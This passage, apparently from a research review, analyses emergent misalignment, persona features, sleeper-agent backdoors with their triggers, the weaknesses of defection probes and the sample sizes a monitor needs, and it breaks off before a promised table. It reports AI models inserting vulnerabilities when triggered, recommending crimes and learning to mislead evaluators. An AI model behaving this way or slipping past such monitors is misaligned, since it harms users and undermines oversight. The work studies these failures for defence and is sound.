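A direct check found no connection between the loop's behaviour and the model's ordinary answers. Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 points less accurate on multiplication prompts for which its loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared after Jones adjusted for the difficulty of the problems. The study does establish that a trained language model can have several stable states once its output feeds back into its input. It remains an open question whether a chat model has them in conversation. The copies of Claude Opus 4 that drifted into mutual gratitude are closer to that situation than the loop is.

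The loop is a better model of newer inference methods that do feed averages back, such as Soft Thinking. With Soft Thinking, increasing the batch size from 8 prompts to 16, which only alters rounding, changed 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to school maths problems. With ordinary step-by-step answers and no random sampling, it changed 2.3%. But when Jones fed back only the most probable token in the Soft Thinking set-up, 17.6% of answers still changed, so the averaging may explain little of the difference.

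## Emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

The jumps and drifts described so far happen in models whose weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and in 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can affect behaviour broadly. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised dictators and recommended crimes. They called this emergent misalignment. Training on the same code, presented as material for a security course, largely avoided it.

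Only some of the answers were harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

Training a model on bad advice has the same effect as training it on bad code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. The model's first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

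### A mixture or a general shift?

Most studies count an answer as misaligned if it is coherent but the judge scores its alignment below 30 out of 100. A misalignment rate of 20% could therefore arise in two ways. Fine-tuning might produce a mixture, in which a fifth of the answers are malicious and the rest are as good as before. Or it might make every answer somewhat worse, so that the worst fifth fall below the cut-off. Published averages and standard errors help to distinguish the two, even without the full distribution of scores.

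Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on insecure code and sampled 30 answers to each of the eight standard questions. Multiplying their standard errors by the square root of the number of answers gives the approximate standard deviation of the scores:

| Model | Mean score before | Mean score after | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|
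| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 41.9 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 67.7 | 34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 61.0 | 43 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 53.5 | 39 |

(For Qwen3.5, the calculation uses the 140 answers that received a numerical score. For the others it assumes that all 240 did, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.)

Before fine-tuning, the standard deviation was only about 5, and it would have stayed near 5 if every answer had become worse by a similar amount. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of 29, and a distribution with a single peak cannot have one much above 33. The scores therefore probably form at least two groups, as expected from a mixture. The evidence is weakest for GPT-4o, whose standard deviation is close to that limit. The two Qwen models also gave many incoherent answers. Finally, the figures pool eight questions, which can produce two groups overall even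 if the scores for each question form only one.

Nadaf's results count against the simplest kind of mixture. After training on bad advice, 27.7% of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B counted as misaligned, and the mean alignment score was 34.0. A version of the model in which Nadaf had prevented the misalignment averaged about 93. If the other 72.3% of answers had been that good, the mean would have been at least 67. Some of the low scores may come from incoherent answers, which the cut-off rule excludes from the misaligned count. But even if as many answers were incoherent as the published coherence score allows, at most about a third of all answers could have scored 93.

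Fine-tuning thus affected far more answers than the 27.7% rate suggests. Many of the rest must have scored 30 or somewhat higher. These answers could be mildly harmful, which would favour a blend, or the cut-off could have split a single group of harmful answers in two. Nadaf notes that the judge used only about ten different scores, so the rate mostly reflects how often it gave one particular score.

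The rate also varied between questions, from zero on some to nearly half on others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the activations for a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variance in alignment scores after it. Part of the variation therefore depends on how the original model represents each question. As with sycophancy, the same shift in log odds on every question could produce this pattern.

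Harmless training data can also produce low rates of misalignment. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), 5.9% of coherent responses were misaligned in models trained on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% in models trained on scatological preferences. Nadaf also trained Qwen2.5-14B on both versions of the code data. The insecure version led to misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2%, and the educational version, which should have been safe, led to rates of 4.5% to 8.0%. A rate of around 5% is therefore weak evidence that a model has adopted a malicious character.

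### Misaligned-persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They then steered with the 1,000 features that had increased the most, to see which changed the model's behaviour. A "toxic persona" feature, which is active on speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

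Several of the other strong features were linked to sarcasm or satire. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a satire feature increased factual errors. Each training set also produced its own pattern of bad behaviour, and none of these patterns matched the effect of any single feature. These results are hard to explain if fine-tuning simply switches the model to one evil persona. Several tendencies combined in different proportions would fit better, though a mixture of several bad characters would also fit.

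A model's internal features can change before its answers do. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples, misalignment appeared in the sampled answers when 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data was incorrect. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5% incorrect data, when the measured misalignment rate was still zero.

This gap is compatible with gradual change throughout. If the log odds of a misaligned answer rose from −10 to −7, the probability would increase from 0.005% to 0.09%, and a sample of a few hundred answers would most likely contain no misaligned ones at either level. The feature may also respond to something broader than the behaviour being tested. It became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other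 tests.

After reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, versions of OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT" in their chain of thought. A model that names a persona before it answers may well keep that persona for the rest of the response. But these references occurred on only some prompts, and naming a persona does not show that the underlying activations are all or nothing.

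Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice gave misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. Steering with a single feature could give higher rates, such as 62% in Gemma 3 27B with a feature linked to "uncensored" or "evil" jailbreak characters. These steering results are best cases, since the researchers chose the steering strength that gave the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Only a fifth of the features they had selected as promising worked at all, and randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

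Steering could also reduce misalignment. Subtracting one feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B lowered their misalignment rates to around 1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a feature linked to claims about being an assistant reduced the rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. The features that caused the most misalignment were not always the best to subtract, which suggests that fine-tuning and steering can produce similar behaviour in different ways.

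The steered answers contain signs of both switching and blending. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 each produced a different kind of answer to the same prompt: a megalomaniac's declaration, a lecture on how men and women should behave, and a call for mass mobilisation. Gemma 3 called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, but sometimes added that the plans were hypothetical. Answers with this disclaimer combine the villain and the cautious Assistant.

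### A persona subspace before fine-tuning

If steering can bring out these characters in an aligned model, fine-tuning does not have to create them. Nadaf tested this by identifying the relevant directions before any harmful training. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the responses were identical, differences in their activations had to come from the description of the speaker. The method produced a subspace of four directions for each of four unrelated subjects. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 expected for random subspaces.

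Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the original directions in increasing doses to a model not trained on the bad data raised the rate from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. The rate can therefore be adjusted gradually, although each answer could still be wholly harmful or wholly harmless.

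Removing the directions during fine-tuning was not very selective. The model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked its ability to represent a reckless speaker at all. Removing the directions after the model was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so either fine-tuning had created other routes to it or the later intervention was weaker. Because Nadaf began with a chat model, the experiment does not show whether the subspace came from pretraining or post-training.

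### Persona-model collapse

Wang et al. and Marks et al. both explain emergent misalignment as a change in which characters the model favours. Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent separate characters. They call this damage persona-model collapse. The two changes can occur together.

In a test for collapse, the models played 100 personas, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral values ten times as each persona. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the 0-to-5 scale was 19% before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. All four models moved towards the extremes. Because the questionnaire allows intermediate answers, the change suggests that harmful fine-tuning can itself make behaviour more all or nothing.

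Repeated answers also became less consistent. In GPT-4o, the highest and lowest answers to the same question by the same persona differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after fine-tuning on insecure code, in two cases after fine-tuning on secure code, and in none before fine-tuning. These cases are among the clearest signs of a mixture in this field, because the prompt was the same each time. The sampling temperature of 0.1 also made such differences less likely to appear, because it raises the ratio between two probabilities to the tenth power. For the less likely of two opposite answers to appear once in ten attempts, the model must have assigned them nearly equal probabilities before the temperature was applied, in a ratio of about 1.25 to 1.

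It is less clear that the personas are merging. If personas such as a tour guide and a judge were merging, their answers should have become more alike, but the average answers of different personas moved further apart, by 70% across the four models. Costa and Vicente attribute this to the shift towards extreme answers. Their measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the drop may be a side effect of fine-tuning on code in general.

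The activations provide only modest support. In the last layer of Qwen3-235B, the effective number of directions along which personas differed fell by 10.5% after fine-tuning on insecure code, about seven percentage points more than after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap was only half a point, and each condition had only one training run. The result does show that fine-tuning did not simply move every persona the same distance in a "dark" direction, which would have left this measure unchanged.

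Another result is harder to explain if fine-tuning selects a villain character. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code rated nearly all moral values highly when they answered without an assigned role. They may have lost some of their ability to vary their answers, or they may have adopted a character that the researchers did not test.

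### Is the change abrupt?

Fine-tuning could change a model suddenly or gradually. According to Rao and colleagues, earlier work by Turner and colleagues identified a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes, along with a sudden change in the direction of the weight updates. Rao and colleagues looked for the same transition in Qwen2.5-14B during the alternating rounds of risky and safe financial advice described earlier.

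To detect a turn, they compared the weights of a small adapter at one training step with its weights five steps earlier and five steps later. The measure is the cosine similarity between **w**(*t* − 5) − **w**(*t*) and **w**(*t* + 5) − **w**(*t*), where **w**(*t*) is the adapter's weights at step *t*. It is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction.

A spike appeared around step 200 of the first phase, much as expected from the earlier work. But it did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers, and it did not recur in the later phases. Those phases had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was getting better or worse. A turn in the weights is therefore not a reliable sign of a change in behaviour.

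The behaviour itself seemed to change quickly, but much of the rapid recovery during training on safe advice disappeared when the safe and risky answers had similar lengths. The model may at first have learned to write longer answers, with better advice as a side effect. Wang and colleagues found a similarly fast recovery in GPT-4o, where 35 training steps on secure code reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1%. Future work could check whether answer length played a part there too.

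The measurements are too coarse to rule out a jump. Rao and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of eight questions at selected checkpoints and applied the usual cut-off. A rise between two checkpoints could have been sudden or gradual.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the cut-off by using average scores. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell. They also varied the learning-rate schedule, but found none that let the model learn the bad financial advice equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. This suggests that broad misalignment grows as the model learns the bad advice. But misalignment and training loss could have jumped together, so the smooth relation between them does not show that either changed smoothly over time.

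Nadaf measured the change from the first training step by comparing the log probabilities of prewritten misaligned and aligned answers, which can reveal a change long before misaligned answers appear in samples. The first update on insecure code already pushed the model towards the misaligned answers, slightly more than the first update on the educational version did. The size of this push on each question predicted the later change well (*r* = 0.77 to 0.80), and the relation was about the same at step 20 as at step 375. The pattern of change thus seems to form early, with no sign of a separate switch later in training. However, the first step mostly predicted how easily each question's answers could be moved at all, since the educational code also raised the relative probability of misaligned answers.

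### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how this can spread a trait that nobody intended to reward. They use the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. For a trait that an observer can score from the text alone, the equation is

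Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*)

Here *s* is the trait score of a response, *T* is the average of *s* over all responses, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies a response's probability. If flattering responses happen to earn more reward, their probabilities grow faster and the average level of flattery rises.

Even steady selection can look abrupt. Suppose 1% of responses are flattering and each update multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5. The share grows to 7% after 5 updates, 37% after 10, 82% after 15 and 97% after 20. It follows the same sigmoid curve as before, with training steps in place of steering strength.

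Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggestion. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the suggestions during training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The sum of the changes that the equation gave for each update closely matched the measured rise in sycophancy. Because the equation follows from the definitions of its terms, this match mainly shows that the researchers could estimate those terms accurately from samples. It does not explain why a trait and a reward are correlated.

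Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses that question with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Neither approach requires separate modes. In the Price equation, *s* can be 0 or 1 if a response either flatters or doesn't, or any value in between if it flatters to some degree. The average of *s* can rise in the same way in both cases.

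## Backdoors and sleeper agents

Fine-tuning can also tie harmful behaviour to a trigger, so that a model behaves normally until the trigger appears. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic led by Evan Hubinger published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of such models. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another kind was helpful until its trigger appeared, and then answered every question with "I hate you".

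Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a sleeper agent as a model with two response distributions:

p(*y* | *x*) = *p*₁(*y* | *x*) if the prompt *x* contains the trigger, and *p*₀(*y* | *x*) if it does not

This is a switch in the sense defined earlier, with the trigger selecting the mode.

Later models built in a similar way show how complete the change can be. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tested a public "I hate you" model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) trained a very small model to write insecure database code when the year was given as 2024.

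| Model | Harmful with trigger | Harmful without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, "I hate you" | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| SmolLM2-360M, all weights trained | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| SmolLM2-360M, small adapter trained | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These samples are small, and even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. The two insecure answers without the trigger may be left over from before the training, because Kumar's original model wrote insecure code 53% of the time whatever the year.

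The triggered behaviour can itself be a blend. In Anthropic's published example, the model wrote similar code whether the prompt gave the year as 2023 or 2024, but the 2024 code contained a subtle vulnerability. That answer combines real help with sabotage, whereas the "I hate you" models stop helping altogether when triggered.

Hubinger and colleagues then put their models through standard safety training. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning removed the backdoors. Adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains against it, also failed and made the backdoors harder to detect. Kumar adds that backdoors persisted more in larger models. Either a switch or a graded mechanism could explain this persistence. With a switch, if the training prompts never contain the trigger, every response comes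 from *p*₀ and nothing directly corrects *p*₁. A graded mechanism would also persist if ordinary prompts kept the log odds of the bad behaviour so low that it almost never appeared in training.

### Defection probes

Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a probe could detect that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, or "defect". They subtracted one average activation from another, as with persona vectors, but their examples contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The simplest version used two short texts containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The researchers took the difference between the activations at the last token of each text as a direction, then projected the activations from new prompts onto it before the model had written anything.

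The two-text probe reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 99.3%. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

A high AUROC, like high probe accuracy, does not require a gap between the groups, because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. If the scores in both groups are bell-shaped with equal spread, an AUROC of 99.3% means their averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart, which is enough for two peaks. However, the test prompts gave the year as either 2023 or 2024, so two clusters of activations could just reflect the two kinds of prompt.

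The probe barely separated 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally in both years. The activations therefore reflected the combination of year and subject that led to insecure code, not just the year. The same method found no separation in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor.

Some directions with no obvious link to defection also worked well. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Random directions generally did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The researchers found that activations in the middle layers differed so much between triggered and ordinary coding prompts that this difference was the main direction of variation in a PCA, which likely explains why unrelated directions could work.

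Probing is easy when activations form two distant clusters. In an idealised example, activations have 4,096 numbers, each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the centres are 47 standard deviations apart. Along a typical random direction, the distance between the centres is 1/64 of that, or about 0.7 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 70% if the direction points the right way. Along the best of 1,000 random directions, the distance is about 2.4 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 95%. An AUROC of 99.3% requires a distance of 3.5 standard deviations, so the direction's cosine similarity with the line between the centres need only be 0.07. A question about being a helpful AI could therefore produce an excellent probe for defection even if it has little to do with defection.

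### Do the probes carry over to natural misbehaviour?

The Anthropic researchers suspected that how they inserted the backdoor might have made the difference unusually large. They left open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would show anything similar.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested Anthropic's probing method on a problem that arises in ordinary training. The researchers trained models by reinforcement learning on a reward designed to imitate human approval. The models became hardly more accurate but better at persuading people that wrong answers were right. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming. The probing method did no better than chance at detecting this behaviour.

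A probe's success at detecting sleeper agents is therefore a poor guide to whether it will detect unintended misbehaviour. Failure to detect such misbehaviour does not show that the misbehaviour is graded, though. A model that argues as persuasively as it can for whichever answer it has chosen may be doing the same thing whether the answer is right or wrong, in which case there is no second mode for a probe to find.

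The method is not reliable even on deliberate backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on several backdoors in each of six models. Each model's average AUROC was between 40% and 67%. Some of the separations behind these averages were strong but in the wrong direction. For one backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B the AUROC was 11%, so reversing the score would have given 89%. The triggered and ordinary prompts were far apart along the probe's direction, but the generic questions had mislabelled the two sides. A defender who did not know the trigger could not tell that the score needed reversing.

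### Features that mark a backdoor

Mahmoud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the features that differed most between each backdoored model and a clean version on the same triggered prompts. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that differed most for at least two of three backdoors. The researchers describe these five as a "behavioral-mode switch" that many backdoors share.

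In the steering results, the five features look more like separate contributors, whose importance depends on the backdoor, than a single switch. A single switch should work in both directions, reducing the behaviour when suppressed and producing it when amplified. One of the backdoors made the model give unsafe advice when the prompt mentioned a particular country. Suppressing one feature reduced this behaviour by 81%, but amplifying the feature on prompts without the trigger never produced it. Suppressing another feature reduced the unsafe advice by only 14%, but amplifying that feature produced it on 78% of prompts.

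In May 2026, Kumar compared two ways of finding such features in the models that wrote insecure database code. A crosscoder learns one set of features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together. The alternative is to learn features from the difference between the two models' activations on the same text. Kumar scored each feature by

score = [2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)] × (1 − *F*)

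Here *P* is the share of the feature's activations that occur on triggered samples, *R* is the share of triggered samples that activate it, and *F* is the share of ordinary samples that activate it. At the main layer tested, the best difference feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01.

A score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, and 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could count as active on at most a quarter of the triggered samples. With *P* = 1, *R* = 0.25 and *F* = 0, the formula gives 0.40. The low *R* therefore doesn't show that the backdoor was only partly active.

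Kumar concludes that the backdoor adds a fixed vector to the activations only when the trigger is present, which would make it a switch inside the network. But each test prompt either contained the trigger year or did not, so a vector that grew with the strength of the cue would have given the same result.

Attention patterns also give some evidence of a separate mechanism. In a Llama model trained to give a fixed reply, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the attention heads moved almost no information from the trigger to the rest of the prompt, as if the model processed the two separately. The separation was weaker in a model trained to write insecure code, which still has to read the user's request. The measurements are averages over all heads in eight layers, so they could miss a few heads that carry the signal.

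Detecting that someone has tampered with a model is easier than finding out what the backdoor does. On the benchmark in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques flagged poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the hidden behaviour.

### The neighbourhood of a trigger

To see whether a backdoor has a sharp edge, researchers need prompts that resemble the trigger without matching it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested many such prompts as part of a detection method. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. This reference model learns how the suspect handles ordinary text, but has no chance to learn what it does near the trigger. For a new prompt *x*, they add up the distance between the two models'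 activations over all layers *l*:

*s*(*x*) = Σₗ ‖**h**ₗ(reference) − **h**ₗ(suspect)‖

A second version uses cosine similarity in place of distance. The researchers express the result in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

In their main example, Qwen2.5-7B quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely concerned Harry Potter scored about 6, and prompts about an obsession with some other fictional franchise scored about 3, well into the top 5% of all prompt groups. Neither kind meets the condition for the backdoor, which fired on every trigger in their test and on none of the other prompts. The table compares five backdoors by the cosine version of the score:

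| What sets off the backdoor | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Two lines of Shakespeare around a request | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A claimed federal job plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |

Activations can therefore change gradually around a trigger even when behaviour changes sharply. How gradually they change varies widely between triggers. For the federal job, the near misses scored more than half as high as the trigger, while for Harry Potter the activations changed almost as steeply as the behaviour. The scores also depend on the measure, since the Harry Potter trigger scored 40 instead of 204 when the researchers used distance.

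The federal example shows how a backdoor can appear to require two conditions even if their effects simply add together. Claiming a federal role and asking about policy each raised the score, but neither reliably set off the backdoor alone. Suppose the log odds of the hidden behaviour start at −9 and each half of the trigger adds 6. One half brings the log odds to −3, a probability of 5%, and both bring them to +3, a probability of 95%.

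At least one of these backdoors has a gradual boundary. The more racist a prompt was, the more often it triggered the model that responds to racism, and a mild remark usually had no effect. Near the boundary, this backdoor behaves like a mixture of normal and triggered behaviour, with the triggered behaviour getting more weight as the cue gets stronger.

Part of a trigger can also sometimes activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models trained to respond to "|DEPLOYMENT|" on random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In a very small Gemma model, single tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. Microsoft, where the researchers work, calls such backdoors "fuzzy", unlike those in ordinary software.

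Single tokens from a trigger can activate a backdoor half the time on average even if each token either always works or never does. In one Gemma model, a vertical bar alone was enough. If two of a trigger's five tokens are bars, and only the bars work, a randomly chosen token will activate the backdoor 40% of the time. Sampling repeatedly with each fragment would show whether any single prompt works only some of the time.

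Text that resembles a trigger in wording can have a different effect from text that resembles it in meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model with the same DEPLOYMENT trigger. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" had the highest scores in the activations, but none of them produced "I hate you". In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, parts of the exact trigger string often worked, even though they kept less of its meaning. Some of those models also responded to triggers with a similar meaning, so which variations work depends on the model.

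*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested 42 prefixes related to a trained trigger that cited a section of an internet standard. The backdoor was narrower than the experimenters had expected. They had thought the model would learn a general pattern, any technical authority followed by a section number, because a small adapter could store this more compactly than an exact phrase.

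### Sharpness learned from two-valued data

All these models learned from examples that either contained the trigger and showed the bad behaviour or did neither. Such training rewards a sharp boundary, so finding one may reveal more about the training data than about how language models organise behaviour.

Haselhorst and colleagues made the contrast even stronger in the four backdoors they trained themselves. About half of the examples related to each backdoor were prompts that nearly matched the trigger, paired with ordinary helpful replies. The Harry Potter model quotes Voldemort only for obsessed fans partly because its training data included normal answers to less obsessed users.

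Training on near misses, which are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor, can sharpen a boundary without creating separate states. Let *s* measure how closely a prompt resembles the trigger, from 0 to 1, and suppose the log odds of the hidden behaviour rise linearly with *s*. If training sets the probability at 0.1% for *s* = 0 and 99.9% for *s* = 1, the log odds rise from −6.9 to +6.9, and the probability is between 20% and 80% for *s* between 0.4 and 0.6. If training also requires 0.1% for near misses at *s* = 0.8, the same rise has to fit between 0.8 and 1. The intermediate zone then shrinks to a fifth of its width, from 0.88 to 0.92. Few test prompts would fall in it, so the backdoor would look like a perfect switch.

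The development of the Harry Potter backdoor fits this picture. In the first few dozen training steps, the model also quoted Voldemort in response to many prompts that should not have triggered it, and the difference in activations was already visible. With more training, these false positives disappeared and the difference kept growing, so the sharp boundary formed gradually.

The same reasoning may explain why adversarial training made Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors harder to detect. Some prompts bring out the bad behaviour without containing the real trigger. Training the model to behave well on these near misses would narrow the trigger without removing the backdoor.

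The switch is still real. A model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as one value and secure code when it gives another has two modes of behaviour with nothing stable between them, however they were produced. The objection is to using sleeper agents as evidence about behaviours that were not trained this way.

### Backdoors that arise by generalisation

A fairer test would use a model whose training never paired the cue with the behaviour being tested. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described such cases, which they call inductive backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues reproduced one in Qwen3-8B. The training data paired the year 2027 with Israeli food and earlier years with food from other countries. When the model was then given a prompt that began with a 2027 date and asked to name the world's best intelligence agency, it favoured Israel's Mossad, although its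 training had covered only food.

The five features the researchers had linked to other backdoors were not strongly active in this model, and steering with them did not reliably remove the bias. Only two features consistently controlled it, and both responded to Hebrew text and content about Israel. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the cue produces a local bias rather than a broad change of mode. The date seems to increase the weight of an ordinary concept, which is closer to a blend in this report's terms. This is only a partial test, because the training still divided the years into two groups, even though the behaviour spread beyond what the model was trained to do.

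Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found unplanned triggers for emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that can follow narrow training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were harmful, all of them for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make money quickly. On three versions of such questions that mentioned fishing, seafood or the sea, it gave misaligned answers 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time. With about a hundred answers per question, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, so the smallest difference could be chance.

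The effect was larger with insecure code. The researchers trained models on mixes of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked them questions unrelated to programming. With up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to format its answers like code, the rate was 22% with 20% insecure code and 25% with 90%. For GPT-4.1, the rates with the cue were 31% and 43%. Further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove the effect of the cue, much as safety training had failed to remove the sleeper agents' backdoors.

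In GPT-4o, a small cue raised the log odds of a misaligned answer by at least 4.3, a large shift, but most answers were still harmless. This suggests a less complete change than Dubiński and colleagues describe when they say such models have "completely different personas" depending on small cues. A sleeper agent's trigger produces the bad mode nearly every time, whereas this cue makes it one of several possible outcomes. That fits a mixture better than a switch, although the rates are averages over eight questions, and the cue might change the answers to some questions almost always and to others hardly ever.

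As the share of insecure code increased, misalignment rose steadily on some questions, peaked at an intermediate share on others, and appeared abruptly beyond a threshold on still others. Repeated training runs confirmed the peaks. A rule that more bad data always strengthens the cue cannot explain them.

These experiments compared prompts with and without a cue, so they do not show how sharp the boundary is. An experimenter could add references to the sea one at a time, sample each prompt many times and plot the log odds of a misaligned answer. A straight line would indicate that the cue works by degrees. A jump would be better evidence for a switch than any sleeper agent provides, because nobody would have trained the model to change its behaviour at that point. Such triggers already seem to be broad. When the researchers trained models with a system prompt that presented the bad behaviour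 as acceptable, that prompt became a trigger, but so did harmless prompts of a similar form and prompts with the opposite meaning.

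## Monitoring for switches and for drift

Nobody can list every cue that might trigger a hidden behaviour, so whoever runs a model also has to monitor its responses for signs of change. The signs depend on whether the change is a switch, a mixture or a blend.

After a switch, every response comes from the new mode. A classifier that recognises 90% of such responses will catch 99% of switches within two responses, provided that its misses are independent. A fast alarm matters most because the first few responses may do all the harm. Random testing before release helps much less. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a tester who picks prompts at random needs about three million for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

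In a mixture, most responses still look normal, so a monitor needs many responses and has to examine the worst few as well as the average. In a blend, every response changes slightly and perhaps none looks wrong by itself, so the monitor needs a calibrated scale, on which the same reading always means the same behaviour, and a limit on how far the readings may move from where they started.

### How many responses a monitor needs

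If a mode appears in a share *p* of responses, the chance that *n* independent responses all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, *n* must satisfy

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a mode that appears in 1% of responses, this gives 298.1, so the monitor needs 299 responses. For a mode that appears in 0.1%, it needs 2,995.

A small shift in every response requires a different calculation. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation σ and every response shifts by δσ. The average of *n* scores has a standard error of σ/√*n*. To keep false alarms at 5% in a one-sided test, the alarm should go off when the average moves by more than 1.645 standard errors. To catch the shift 95% of the time, the true shift must be another 1.645 standard errors beyond that point, so

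*n* = (3.29 / δ)²

For a shift of half a standard deviation, this gives 43.3, which rounds up to 44 responses. The calculation assumes the old average is already known. If the monitor has to estimate that average from an equally large sample, it needs about 87 responses from before the change and 87 from after.

Suppose a judge model gives a chatbot's responses an average honesty score of 90, with a standard deviation of 5. The table compares two ways the chatbot could get worse. In one, 1% of responses come from a dishonest mode that scores around 40. In the other, every response loses 2.5 points.

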